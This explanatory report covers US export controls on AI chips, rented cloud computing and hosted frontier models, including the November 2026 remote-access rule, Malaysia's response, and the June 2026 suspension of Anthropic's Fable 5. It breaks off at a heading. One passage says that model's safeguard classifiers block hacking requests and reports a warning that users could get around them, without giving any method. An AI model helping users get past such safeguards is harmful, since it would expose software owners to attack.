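# Government control over cloud computing and access to frontier AI models for national security

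## What governments want to control and where access can be cut

Governments have long licensed the sale of weapons. In October 2022 the United States put similar controls on the chips used for artificial intelligence, and it has since extended them to the rental of those chips and the use of finished AI models. The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them American, build these models. Most customers never possess a copy. They use the model over the internet, on machines in somebody else's data centre, and keep access only as long as several other parties continue to supply it.

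A government can use that arrangement against a rival. But its own armed forces, hospitals and banks may depend on the same machines, so it also has reason to defend the buildings that house them.

### The path of a request

Suppose an engineer in Lyon asks Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, to find a fault in some software. Anthropic's servers first check that her account is valid and paid up, and they can also check which country she is writing from. Her request then passes through the company's interface, which is a website or app for people and an API (application programming interface) for other programs. Filters there may block it. If they don't, it goes to a data centre, where a group of chips holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, in memory. The chips turn her text into numbers, use the weights to compute an answer and send it back piece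 by piece.

With hosted access, customers use a model while its weights stay on the provider's machines, so the provider can cut them off by closing their accounts. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them on their own hardware, which doesn't require an account that someone could close.

The data centre in this example probably doesn't belong to Anthropic. According to *AI Chip Owners*, a running estimate by the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic gets its computing power mainly from Amazon and Google. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, relies mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. These suppliers rent out computing power, known as cloud capacity. The big cloud companies also offer the developers' models through their own interfaces. If the engineer's employer buys Claude that way, her account is with Amazon or Google, and either that company or Anthropic can refuse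 her access. Anthropic may also lack operational control over the machines that process her requests, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out.

### Export licences and BIS

A government needs legal authority to make a company drop a customer. In the United States, the main legal tool is the export licence, which is official permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient for a stated use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issues these licences for "dual-use" items, which are commercial goods, software and technology that also have military uses. BIS keeps a list of controlled items. An exporter must determine what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it, because any of these can make a licence necessary.

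Exports that require a licence can still be approved. BIS reviews each application with other departments, including Defense, under a policy it announces in advance, and that policy often determines the outcome. Applicants should expect refusal under a "presumption of denial" but have a real chance of approval under "case-by-case review". In January 2026 BIS moved chips such as Nvidia's H200 from the first policy to the second for shipments from the United States to China, on certain conditions. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so the same company had a better chance of importing such a chip into Shanghai than into Singapore.

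Export controls also cover reexports, which move an item from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which pass it from one holder to another within a foreign country. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* explains that a deemed export happens when somebody releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to that person's own country, so a laboratory in California may need a licence to show controlled technology to a foreign employee (permanent residents are exempt). BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company, without a general rule, by sending it an "is informed" letter. The agency measures a chip's processing power as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations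 a second has a TPP of 16,000.

BIS does not always write its own rules. When BIS (2026) announced new limits on remote access to chips in November, it stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written them. It can also be slow to decide on licence applications, and exporters cannot ship the goods while they wait. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) found that applications moved more slowly on average during most of the first year and a half of the second Trump administration than in the four years before.

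### Who can refuse, and how fast

Hosted access is the quickest layer to cut. The provider closes an account, blocks a country or withdraws a model, and users notice at their next request. When the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend two models for all foreign nationals, the company cut off every customer because sorting them by nationality would have been difficult. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites the episode as proof that even users in allied countries can lose a frontier model overnight.

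A developer can refuse to hand over a copy of a model's weights while it keeps them on its own machines or on rented ones it trusts. After a release or a theft, refusing no longer cuts off access, because the holder needs nothing further from the developer except perhaps updates. In the US, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a licence requirement for the weights of certain advanced closed models. The agency announced four months later that it would not enforce the framework, and in November 2026 it removed the entry for model weights from the control list.

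A cloud company can lock out a tenant about as fast as a model provider can lock out a user, but the effect may be much wider. The tenant may be a developer with millions of customers, all of whom lose service unless the developer has capacity on another cloud. Legal deadlines for cloud companies have allowed more time than a cutoff takes. The November rule covers data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that operators already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence. That period ends in mid-February 2027.

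The company that designs a chip, the factory that makes it, the firm that builds it into servers, and any government with power over one of them can each refuse to supply it. Manufacturing is the most concentrated step, since almost all of the computing power behind notable AI models comes from chips made by a single foundry in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI (2026). New deliveries can stop within weeks. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a press report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. It adds that Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that servers already on order would not arrive. These accounts were published about two weeks after the November rule took effect. They are second-hand and do not quote any of the companies.

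In its guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) told bona fide data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using chips they had already installed, provided they otherwise complied with the regulations. Refusing to supply new chips therefore does little immediate harm, but the harm grows as the installed chips age and competitors get newer ones.

### How concentrated the computing power is

Each country's share of AI computing power depends on whether one counts by location, owner or user. By location, the United States is far ahead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that, since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026 alone. China's share is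 about 18% if one counts chips rather than computing power, but many of its chips are weaker models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than one cluster in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon and Anthropic share.

Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has around a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of Google's share runs on chips of its own design. Epoch AI puts the share of all Chinese companies together at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia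 H100s (a standard AI chip) into China by the end of 2025, which would be roughly a third of all the computing power in the country. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Computing power is less unevenly distributed when measured by user. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that in December 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates have wide margins of error, and DeepMind's true number could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. OpenAI uses about 10–15% of the world's working supply, and the five together probably use less than half of it, as Epoch AI estimated separately.

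The US government can therefore influence most of the world's AI computing power by pressuring five companies. That includes much of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use, since those two own very little hardware. Closing off the best-known labs would still leave more than half of the world's supply in other hands, some of it for rent.

The size of the American lead in computing power depends partly on policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 scenario study, projects that strict enforcement on smuggling, remote access and chip licences would widen the lead over the computing power available to Chinese firms from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027. In that scenario, the lead in 2030 ranges from fivefold to seventeenfold, depending mainly on how many chips China can make itself.

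### Three aims

"National security" covers at least three goals a government may have. It may want to deny a rival the means to train or use a powerful model. It may want its own forces and agencies to get the model or the machines when they need them and on terms they accept. Or it may want to protect the infrastructure against attack, theft and power failure.

Gaining access to a model and cutting off other people's access are easily confused, and the US government did both in June 2026. Early that month, an executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to see certain models before anyone else. The arrangement takes no working service from foreign customers. Ten days later, an order to Anthropic led to the suspension of two models, for Americans as well as foreign customers, and gave the government no model to use. RUSI treats both measures as steps in "securitisation",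 a process in which officials recast an issue as a threat grave enough to take it out of ordinary politics. That seems a fair account of the political mood, though the two measures have little in common in their effects.

The aims can also conflict. RUSI expects that denying access will push other countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese, and each lost customer weakens the suppliers on which the state itself relies. Protecting data centres against failure also leaves fewer chips for military or commercial work, because some must be held in reserve. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) notes that a fully fault-tolerant data centre needs a duplicate of everything, including AI hardware, at a time when demand for computing power already exceeds supply.

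| Layer | Deny access to rivals | Secure access for one's own state | Protect the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export licences for chips and servers | Rated orders (government-backed orders that suppliers must fill first) | Security checks on foreign components |
| Cloud capacity | Licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies | Rated orders; reserved capacity; sovereign clouds | Physical and cyber standards; air defence |
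| Weights | Licences for exporting weights (on the US books 2025–26, never enforced) | Government review before release; copies on government machines | Safeguards against theft |
| Hosted access | Orders to suspend foreign users | Contract terms; the threat of exclusion from government work | Backup service from other sites |

The table sorts instruments by their main purpose, but some could fit in two columns. Review before release, for instance, also lets a government object to a model it does not want rivals to have.

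### When a commercial service joins the defence industrial base

The defence industrial base is the set of companies and facilities that a country's armed forces depend on for goods and services. It includes shipyards, but also a small firm that makes one valve for a submarine. A commercial service usually becomes part of the base gradually, through contracts, and there may be no specific date when it joined.

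When a government treats cloud computing or AI models as a matter of national security, it may gain the power to put its own orders ahead of other customers'. The supplier also takes on security duties. For example, a commercial cloud that hosts US federal systems has to meet the physical and cyber standards of the FedRAMP programme. Officials start to care who owns the company, where its parts come from and whether its managers will refuse certain uses. A disagreement over such uses can end with a supply-chain risk designation, which excludes a supplier's products from government systems or contracts on security grounds. Anthropic received one after a dispute with the Pentagon. An enemy may also treat cloud sites as military targets, as Iran did when its drones struck three Amazon sites in the Gulf in March 2026.

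The United States recognises sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, including the defence industrial base, and each has a lead federal agency. Data centres have no sector of their own and fall under several, depending on whom they serve. The American Security Project complains that no agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on a data centre, and it wants Congress to create a seventeenth sector for them.

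The older members of the defense industrial base are also a poor guide to how a cloud behaves. A factory that makes artillery shells, for example, sells mainly to the army, which stores the shells in depots. If the factory shuts, the army still has the shells it bought, and they stay the same for months.

Governments and militaries share cloud machines with civilian customers. According to Epoch, OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve its products to around a billion people. If a ministry gets priority access to that computing power, other users have to wait. A missile aimed at the military's share of a data centre would also hit the machines civilians use.

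Customers also cannot stockpile cloud computing. It is a continuous service, so the supplier, or a government with authority over the supplier, can withdraw all of it at once, even from users who have paid for it and planned around it.

Providers also replace models, adjust filters and repair flaws on machines the customer never sees. This means a security fix can reach every user the same day. But unlike a batch of shells, which an army can test and then store, a hosted model needs testing again after each update. The supplier decides when those updates happen unless the contract says otherwise.

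## Export controls on rented computing power

In October 2022 the United States stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips without a licence, but it left them free to rent the same chips abroad. A developer in Shenzhen could log in to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on a thousand Nvidia H100s and download the finished weights. The rental required no licence, although BIS would almost certainly have refused to let the developer import the chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap indirectly, by placing new conditions on the chips and their owners, while logging in remains unregulated.

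### Why remote use did not count as an export

US export law applies to items, and a customer who rents a chip over the internet never receives one, only the results of processing the data they send. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes a similar position on software, under which an American company could let foreigners use its software on an American server as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

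The deemed-export rule doesn't cover rentals either, because a person who runs a training job on an H100 learns almost nothing about how to make the chip.

The 2009 opinion was a little odd even at the time. The United States already controlled exports of supercomputers, partly because of what people could calculate with them, and a weapons designer can run the same calculations on a rented machine. But few companies then rented out machines on that scale. AI made this gap in the controls much more important, because a model trained on rented chips is just as capable as one trained on owned chips, and its developer keeps the weights when the lease ends.

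Renting computing power leaves a customer weaker than owning chips in one respect, because the provider can cut off access. A government that wants leverage over a Chinese laboratory might even prefer that the laboratory rent from a cooperative provider than own its chips. The first serious proposal for regulating these rentals aimed mostly to identify the customers.

### Attempts to close the gap

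In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies, and the foreign firms that resell their services, to identify their foreign customers. They would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, establish who ultimately owned each customer, and report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The proposal would have let the department restrict accounts for particular people or countries, but it did not generally ban Chinese customers. It also did not cover a Malaysian company that bought Nvidia chips and rented them out itself.

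Lennart Heim and co-authors made the broader case for such duties two months later in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips running together for weeks, and only a few companies rent out clusters of that size. They already meter chip-hours to bill customers. Heim and his co-authors therefore proposed that cloud providers act as intermediaries for the regulator. Providers would secure their infrastructure against theft, keep records of large users, verify what customers were doing and cut off those who broke the rules.

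There are good objections to requiring cloud providers to monitor their customers. A provider can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but it often can't see what the customer computes, and customers with trade secrets or private data don't want it to. Some of the largest providers also compete with their customers in AI, which gives them a conflict of interest. A customer who wants to avoid scrutiny can divide its work among several providers, so that each sees only a modest account, or move to a country without the requirement. If customers move, providers in the United States lose business and the regulator loses the information it wanted. And since developers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computing power, smaller and smaller accounts deserve attention.

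The objection about moving abroad was particularly damaging to the 2024 proposal, which covered only American providers and their resellers. The department did not issue a final rule before President Biden left office. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal's AI reporting requirement.

The Remote Access Security Act would address rented computing power more directly by adding remote access to the activities that BIS may control, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS could then require a licence for remote access to a chip, wherever the chip is located. The House of Representatives passed one version of the bill in September 2024 and another in January 2026.

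Without that power, BIS relied on its existing authority. In May 2025 it warned that supplying chips to a foreign cloud company could require a licence if the supplier knew that a Chinese customer would use them to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

The January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China also addressed the risk that an approved Chinese buyer might let a blacklisted organisation use its chips over a network. Applicants had to supply lists of remote users, and the conditions in the Federal Register require the buyer to run "rigorous" customer checks to keep unauthorised parties out. The rule also limits total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what its maker ships to American customers.

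On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that subsidiaries of companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (a group known as D:5 that includes China) need a licence for advanced chips even if they operate elsewhere. The requirement dates from November 2023. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that many in the industry were unsure whether it still applied after BIS announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion framework.

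By the summer of 2026, a Chinese company could not avoid the controls by having its Singapore subsidiary buy the chips. But the guidance did not apply if the Chinese company rented chips that an unrelated Singaporean company had bought.

### What the November rule requires

BIS issued the new 132-page rule as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public can comment on it. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice and comment. The public has until 19 January 2027 to respond.

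The main provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.24, can require a licence to export, reexport or transfer in-country an advanced chip or server. According to the preamble of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the requirement applies when there is "knowledge" that the item will go into a data centre that gives a company from a Country Group D:5 country or Macau access to a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly. A customer is covered if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places. Related software and technology need a licence on the same terms.

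The export regulations define "knowledge" more broadly than ordinary speech does, to include awareness of a high probability. BIS can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. A chip seller who deliberately avoids asking a Johor data centre about its tenants could therefore still be found to have knowledge. However, the test applies at the time of the transaction, so a seller who asked sensible questions and was convincingly lied to may have a defence.

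The threshold for a significant volume is 12,000,000 TPP. The rule combines the computing power of "linked data centres", so operators can't get under the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among neighbouring buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

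The preamble is less clear about whether several Chinese customers count together toward the threshold, since it refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. An operator with ten small Chinese customers could be far below the threshold if they are counted separately and above it if they are counted together.

The new rule also covers a data centre that installs chips for permitted customers and takes on a large Chinese customer a year later. Export law treats a change of end use or end user within a foreign country as an in-country transfer, even if the chips haven't moved, and the rule uses that definition. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, needs a licence before the Chinese customer's access passes the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the person who now has the chips took no part in the original sale.

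US export controls often exempt foreign-made products with only a small share of American content, under the *de minimis* provisions. The rule also removes this exemption, so a controlled American chip stays controlled inside a server that a foreign company assembled.

For data centres that already served such customers above the threshold, the 90-day period ends on 17 February 2027. If they continue without a licence after that date, they "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case, so a Singaporean data centre operator that wants to rent advanced chips to a Chinese company has a real chance of approval. After the January rule, a subsidiary of that company that wants to own the same chips in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial.

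An operator may still be uncomfortable applying for permission to continue a service, because the application would reveal to BIS that the operator has already been providing it. Morrison Foerster regards some of the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier rentals as contestable.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, are the only type of use exempt from this provision. They need no licence at any scale because, according to BIS, they do not pose the same threat to national security. There is also a 30-day grace period for certain shipments already on their way.

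The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies based in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption does not extend to the rental provision, so an American cloud company can ship chips to its site in Malaysia without a licence but will still need one to rent a large block of them to a Chinese developer.

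The table shows how these provisions apply to a few hypothetical cases in which no party is on a blacklist and nobody plans a military use.

| Case | Licence before 19 November 2026 | Licence now |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore buys 100 H100s | Yes | Yes |
| A French company buys 2,000 H100s for a site in France and rents them to a Chinese developer | No | Yes |
| The French company buys and rents out only 500 | No | No |
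| A Malaysian company imports 500 H100s for Malaysian customers | No | Yes, because of the country |
| An American company ships 2,000 H100s to its own site in Malaysia for American customers | No | No, but the exporter files reports |
| The American company later rents those 2,000 chips to a Chinese developer | No | Yes |

The rental provision does not seem to cover data centres in the United States, because a chip that an American company buys and installs in Virginia is not exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. On that reading, a Chinese developer can still rent chips in Virginia without a licence, though it can no longer freely rent them in Johor. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the power to close that gap too. The November rule did not settle the general question of whether remote use is an export, and the 2009 opinion still applies in a narrower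 form.

The same document tightens checks on factories that make advanced chips for foreign designers and repeals the control on model weights.

### What 12 million TPP can do

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 989 by the bit length of 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, so a customer reaches the threshold of 12,000,000 with roughly 760 chips. The number falls as chips improve. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so around 330 are enough.

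At full speed, 760 H100s perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so a realistic figure is about 40% of that, or 3 × 10¹⁷. The time needed for a training run is then the total number of operations divided by this rate:

- 10²⁵ operations ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷ per second) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or a little over a year
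- 10²⁶ operations ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷ per second) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or between ten and eleven years

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The executive order that Trump revoked in 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A developer who stays below the BIS threshold could reach the European figure given enough time, but reaching the executive order's figure would take so long that the model would be obsolete before it was finished.

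These times assume 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations a second, but its TPP stays the same because the bit length is halved. A developer that can train with 8-bit numbers can therefore do up to twice as many operations within the same allowance.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did much of its training that way for V3, the model it released at the end of 2024. According to its technical report, the full training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. On 760 chips, that would take about 3,700 hours, or five months. So a company could train a model like V3 on rented chips today without exceeding the threshold, provided it already knew how. Learning how also takes a lot of computing power, because developers run many experiments before they commit to a long run, and every experiment would have to fit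 on the same 760 chips.

OpenAI's estimated computing power at the end of 2025 was more than 2,000 times the threshold. The rule therefore seems to stop a Chinese company from renting enough computing power in one place to reach the frontier, while universities, start-ups and firms that adapt existing models can mostly carry on.

The threshold limits both training and serving models, and the preamble mentions both. OpenAI used about half of its computing power to serve roughly a billion users. At that rate, 760 H100s would serve about 900,000. This estimate is rough because smaller models need much less computing power per answer, but a Chinese company with tens of millions of foreign users would probably need a licence or another source of chips.

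Serving a model is easier to divide between sites than training one, though. The chips in a training run must exchange results constantly, so 700 chips in Johor and 700 in São Paulo are a poor substitute for 1,400 in one hall. User requests are independent, so a company can split them between sites. If it rents from several unconnected operators and stays under the threshold with each, the rule's definition of linked data centres may not cover the arrangement.

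### Who is the customer?

A provider can easily identify a Chinese customer when a Chinese company's name is on the contract. This is harder when there are several companies between the owner of the chips and the person who uses them. The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. Company registers help with this in some places, but in others they list a local director and a holding company in a third country and give no further information about ownership.

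*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed, operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba. The chips were in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL. If the report is right, YTL's tenant was a Malaysian company with a Singaporean parent, so checking where the tenant was headquartered would not have revealed the Chinese user. The words "direct or indirect" in the new rule are evidently meant to cover such arrangements. But the landlord still has to find out who the user is, and neither the tenant nor the user has much reason to disclose it.

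Even governments have trouble with these structures. In late November BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods. It listed three of the seven under Malaysia, but the Malaysian trade ministry replied that one of them, PT Megaspeed International, was not a Malaysian company and neither ran nor rented a data centre there. Tan identifies it as an Indonesian subsidiary.

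Another weakness of the headquarters test is that companies can move. If a Chinese founder sets up a genuine parent company in Singapore, the founder's nationality doesn't by itself make the company Chinese under the rule. BIS could still argue that the real headquarters are in China, but it would need evidence of where the managers work and who gives them instructions.

Because of the exception for recommender systems, providers must also know something about the work itself. If a Chinese online shop rents 5,000 H100s in Thailand to recommend products, the rental provision doesn't apply, but it would if the shop's engineers used 2,000 of those chips at night to train a chatbot. Power use and network traffic could give the operator some idea of the job's size and how its activity varies over time. It is harder to distinguish a large recommender from a language model this way, and some recommenders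 now use similar designs. Many operators will probably ask for a written promise and the right to audit.

### Enforcement outside the United States

In the American view, US export law still applies to a chip after it is resold abroad. An operator in Johor that bought second-hand servers from a Thai company, and has never dealt with an American, therefore has duties under the rule, but BIS cannot search its building. The agency has few officers stationed abroad, and they generally depend on the host government's cooperation for inspections. Inspections also have limited value against remote use, because an inspector can count the chips in a hall and check their serial numbers but cannot see who is logged in to them. Malaysia's trade ministry had made routine visits to data centres that Speedmatrix occupied, according to Tan's report, and described them as regular monitoring.

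BIS mostly relies on its influence over future supply. A data centre company needs new chips every few years to stay in business, and it may get none if it is on the Entity List. The deadline clause likewise threatens operators with future export restrictions. The threat should worry a large operator that plans to expand, but it matters less to a small intermediary that buys one batch of chips, rents them to a single Chinese customer until they wear out and then closes.

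Governments that tolerate evasion of the rule could also face penalties. The Commerce Department says it will watch for such countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security lists possible consequences, including import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. Import restrictions are an unusually heavy penalty for a dispute about rented computing power, since they could harm exporters who have no part in it.

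It is also unclear how well BIS will handle the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The agency, already slower than it used to be, must now interpret a text from the Treasury and the National Security Council, answer questions about it and process the licence applications. If it can't process them by February, operators that applied in good time will have to choose between dropping a customer and risking their supply of chips.

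### Supporters, industry and the affected countries

The best argument for the rule is consistency. If a Chinese laboratory may not own a thousand H100s because of what it could train on them, it makes little sense to let it use the same chips remotely. BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through remote computing arrangements in third countries. The preamble lists the uses BIS fears, including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Supporters can also point to Rhodium Group's projection that strict enforcement would double America's lead in 2027, though the projection combines several measures and doesn't isolate this rule's effect.

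Companies have so far complained more about the uncertainty than about the aim. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites as key issues for public comments. In Malaysia, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported a call for clearer guidance and for support for companies that must deal with the licences.

Malaysia's response is the easiest to follow among the affected countries. Its government has cooperated in practice while keeping some distance in public. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centre operators should comply with the American restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that he was also asking Washington to clarify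 the licence requirements and the provision of data centre services to third parties. The government planned to notify all 117 approved data centre projects once it officially received the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Of these projects, 55 were operating in November.

When BIS blacklisted the seven Megaspeed companies a few days later, Malaysia responded within a day. Its investment authority was to advise every data centre operator not to host, lease space to or serve them. The advice was not binding, and the ministry promised action only against parties that had broken a law. But BIS could not have warned every operator in the country with its own staff, and this warning would come from the authority that handles the operators' investments.

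Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim sounded more defiant on 1 December. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he would accept a condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. He would not accept limits that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own markets. These remarks concern chip exports, while the November rule covers chips imported into Malaysia and the customers who use them. Anwar did say he had concerns about the restrictions on data centres, but the position he took in parliament doesn't conflict with them.

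Malaysia has a lot to lose from a dispute with either the United States or China. Data centres and cloud computing made up 123.5 billion ringgit, or 35.2%, of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). Across all industries, American investors put about 60 billion ringgit into the country in that period, and Chinese investors put in about 38 billion.

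Lenders became nervous before BIS released the rule. Three days earlier, on 13 November, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, according to banking executives. The smuggling investigation and the expectation of new controls must account for that, so not all of it is an effect of the rule.

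Later reports suggest that lenders are judging projects by their customers. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that funders had become more selective, and that projects with many Chinese customers or no clear way to comply could struggle to find funding. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project, now in Shanghai, thought that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-east Asia "may not happen". He said some operators had reserved large amounts of electricity in advance, half of it for Chinese clients. His estimate is one anonymous person's guess, and other tenants may take part of the capacity.

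American cloud companies are well placed to take over data-centre capacity in Malaysia. They can bring chips into the country without a licence, whereas a Malaysian or Singaporean competitor has to apply and wait, even if none of its customers is Chinese. BIS can defend this as a security measure because it has more power over American companies than over foreign ones. Malaysia may end up with an industry that has fewer Chinese tenants and more American owners, which would make it more exposed to future decisions in Washington.

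## Export controls on the use of a model

In January 2025 the United States put the weights of some AI models on its export control list. The entry, 4E091, was part of the AI Diffusion framework and covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. A developer would generally have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, for example to a data centre in Mumbai that served Indian customers. The framework made an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or a listed ally, such as Germany, that received the weights in one of those allied countries. The entry did not cover open-weight models, which anyone could already download.

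The entry did not affect hosted access, so a developer could have served the same Indian customers from machines in Virginia without a licence. The threshold was also based only on training computation, so it would not have covered a dangerous model trained with less computation.

BIS never enforced entry 4E091. It announced in May 2025 that it would not apply the framework, but it did not formally remove the entry until 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster explains. Some accounts, including Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, incorrectly treat the 2025 announcement as the repeal. The entry was still in the regulations in June 2026, when the Commerce Department first stopped a company from offering a model to foreigners, but the department relied on other powers and applied them to people who would never hold the model's weights.

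### Release and recall

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. The government tested Fable 5 before the release and approved it, according to a person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

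On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that users could get around the safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico reconstruction, cites a person familiar with the discussions who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

Senior officials met on Friday morning and then held three calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urging him to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Fortune (2026) describes an ultimatum to fix the problem or take the model down. A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and reached him by phone within an hour and 15 minutes. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. On that timeline, Anthropic had about four hours between the first call and the letter, which was hardly enough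 time to build and test a fix.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the passage and reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, while Anthropic says the order took effect immediately.

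Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, as the company told customers that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

### The legal basis of the letter

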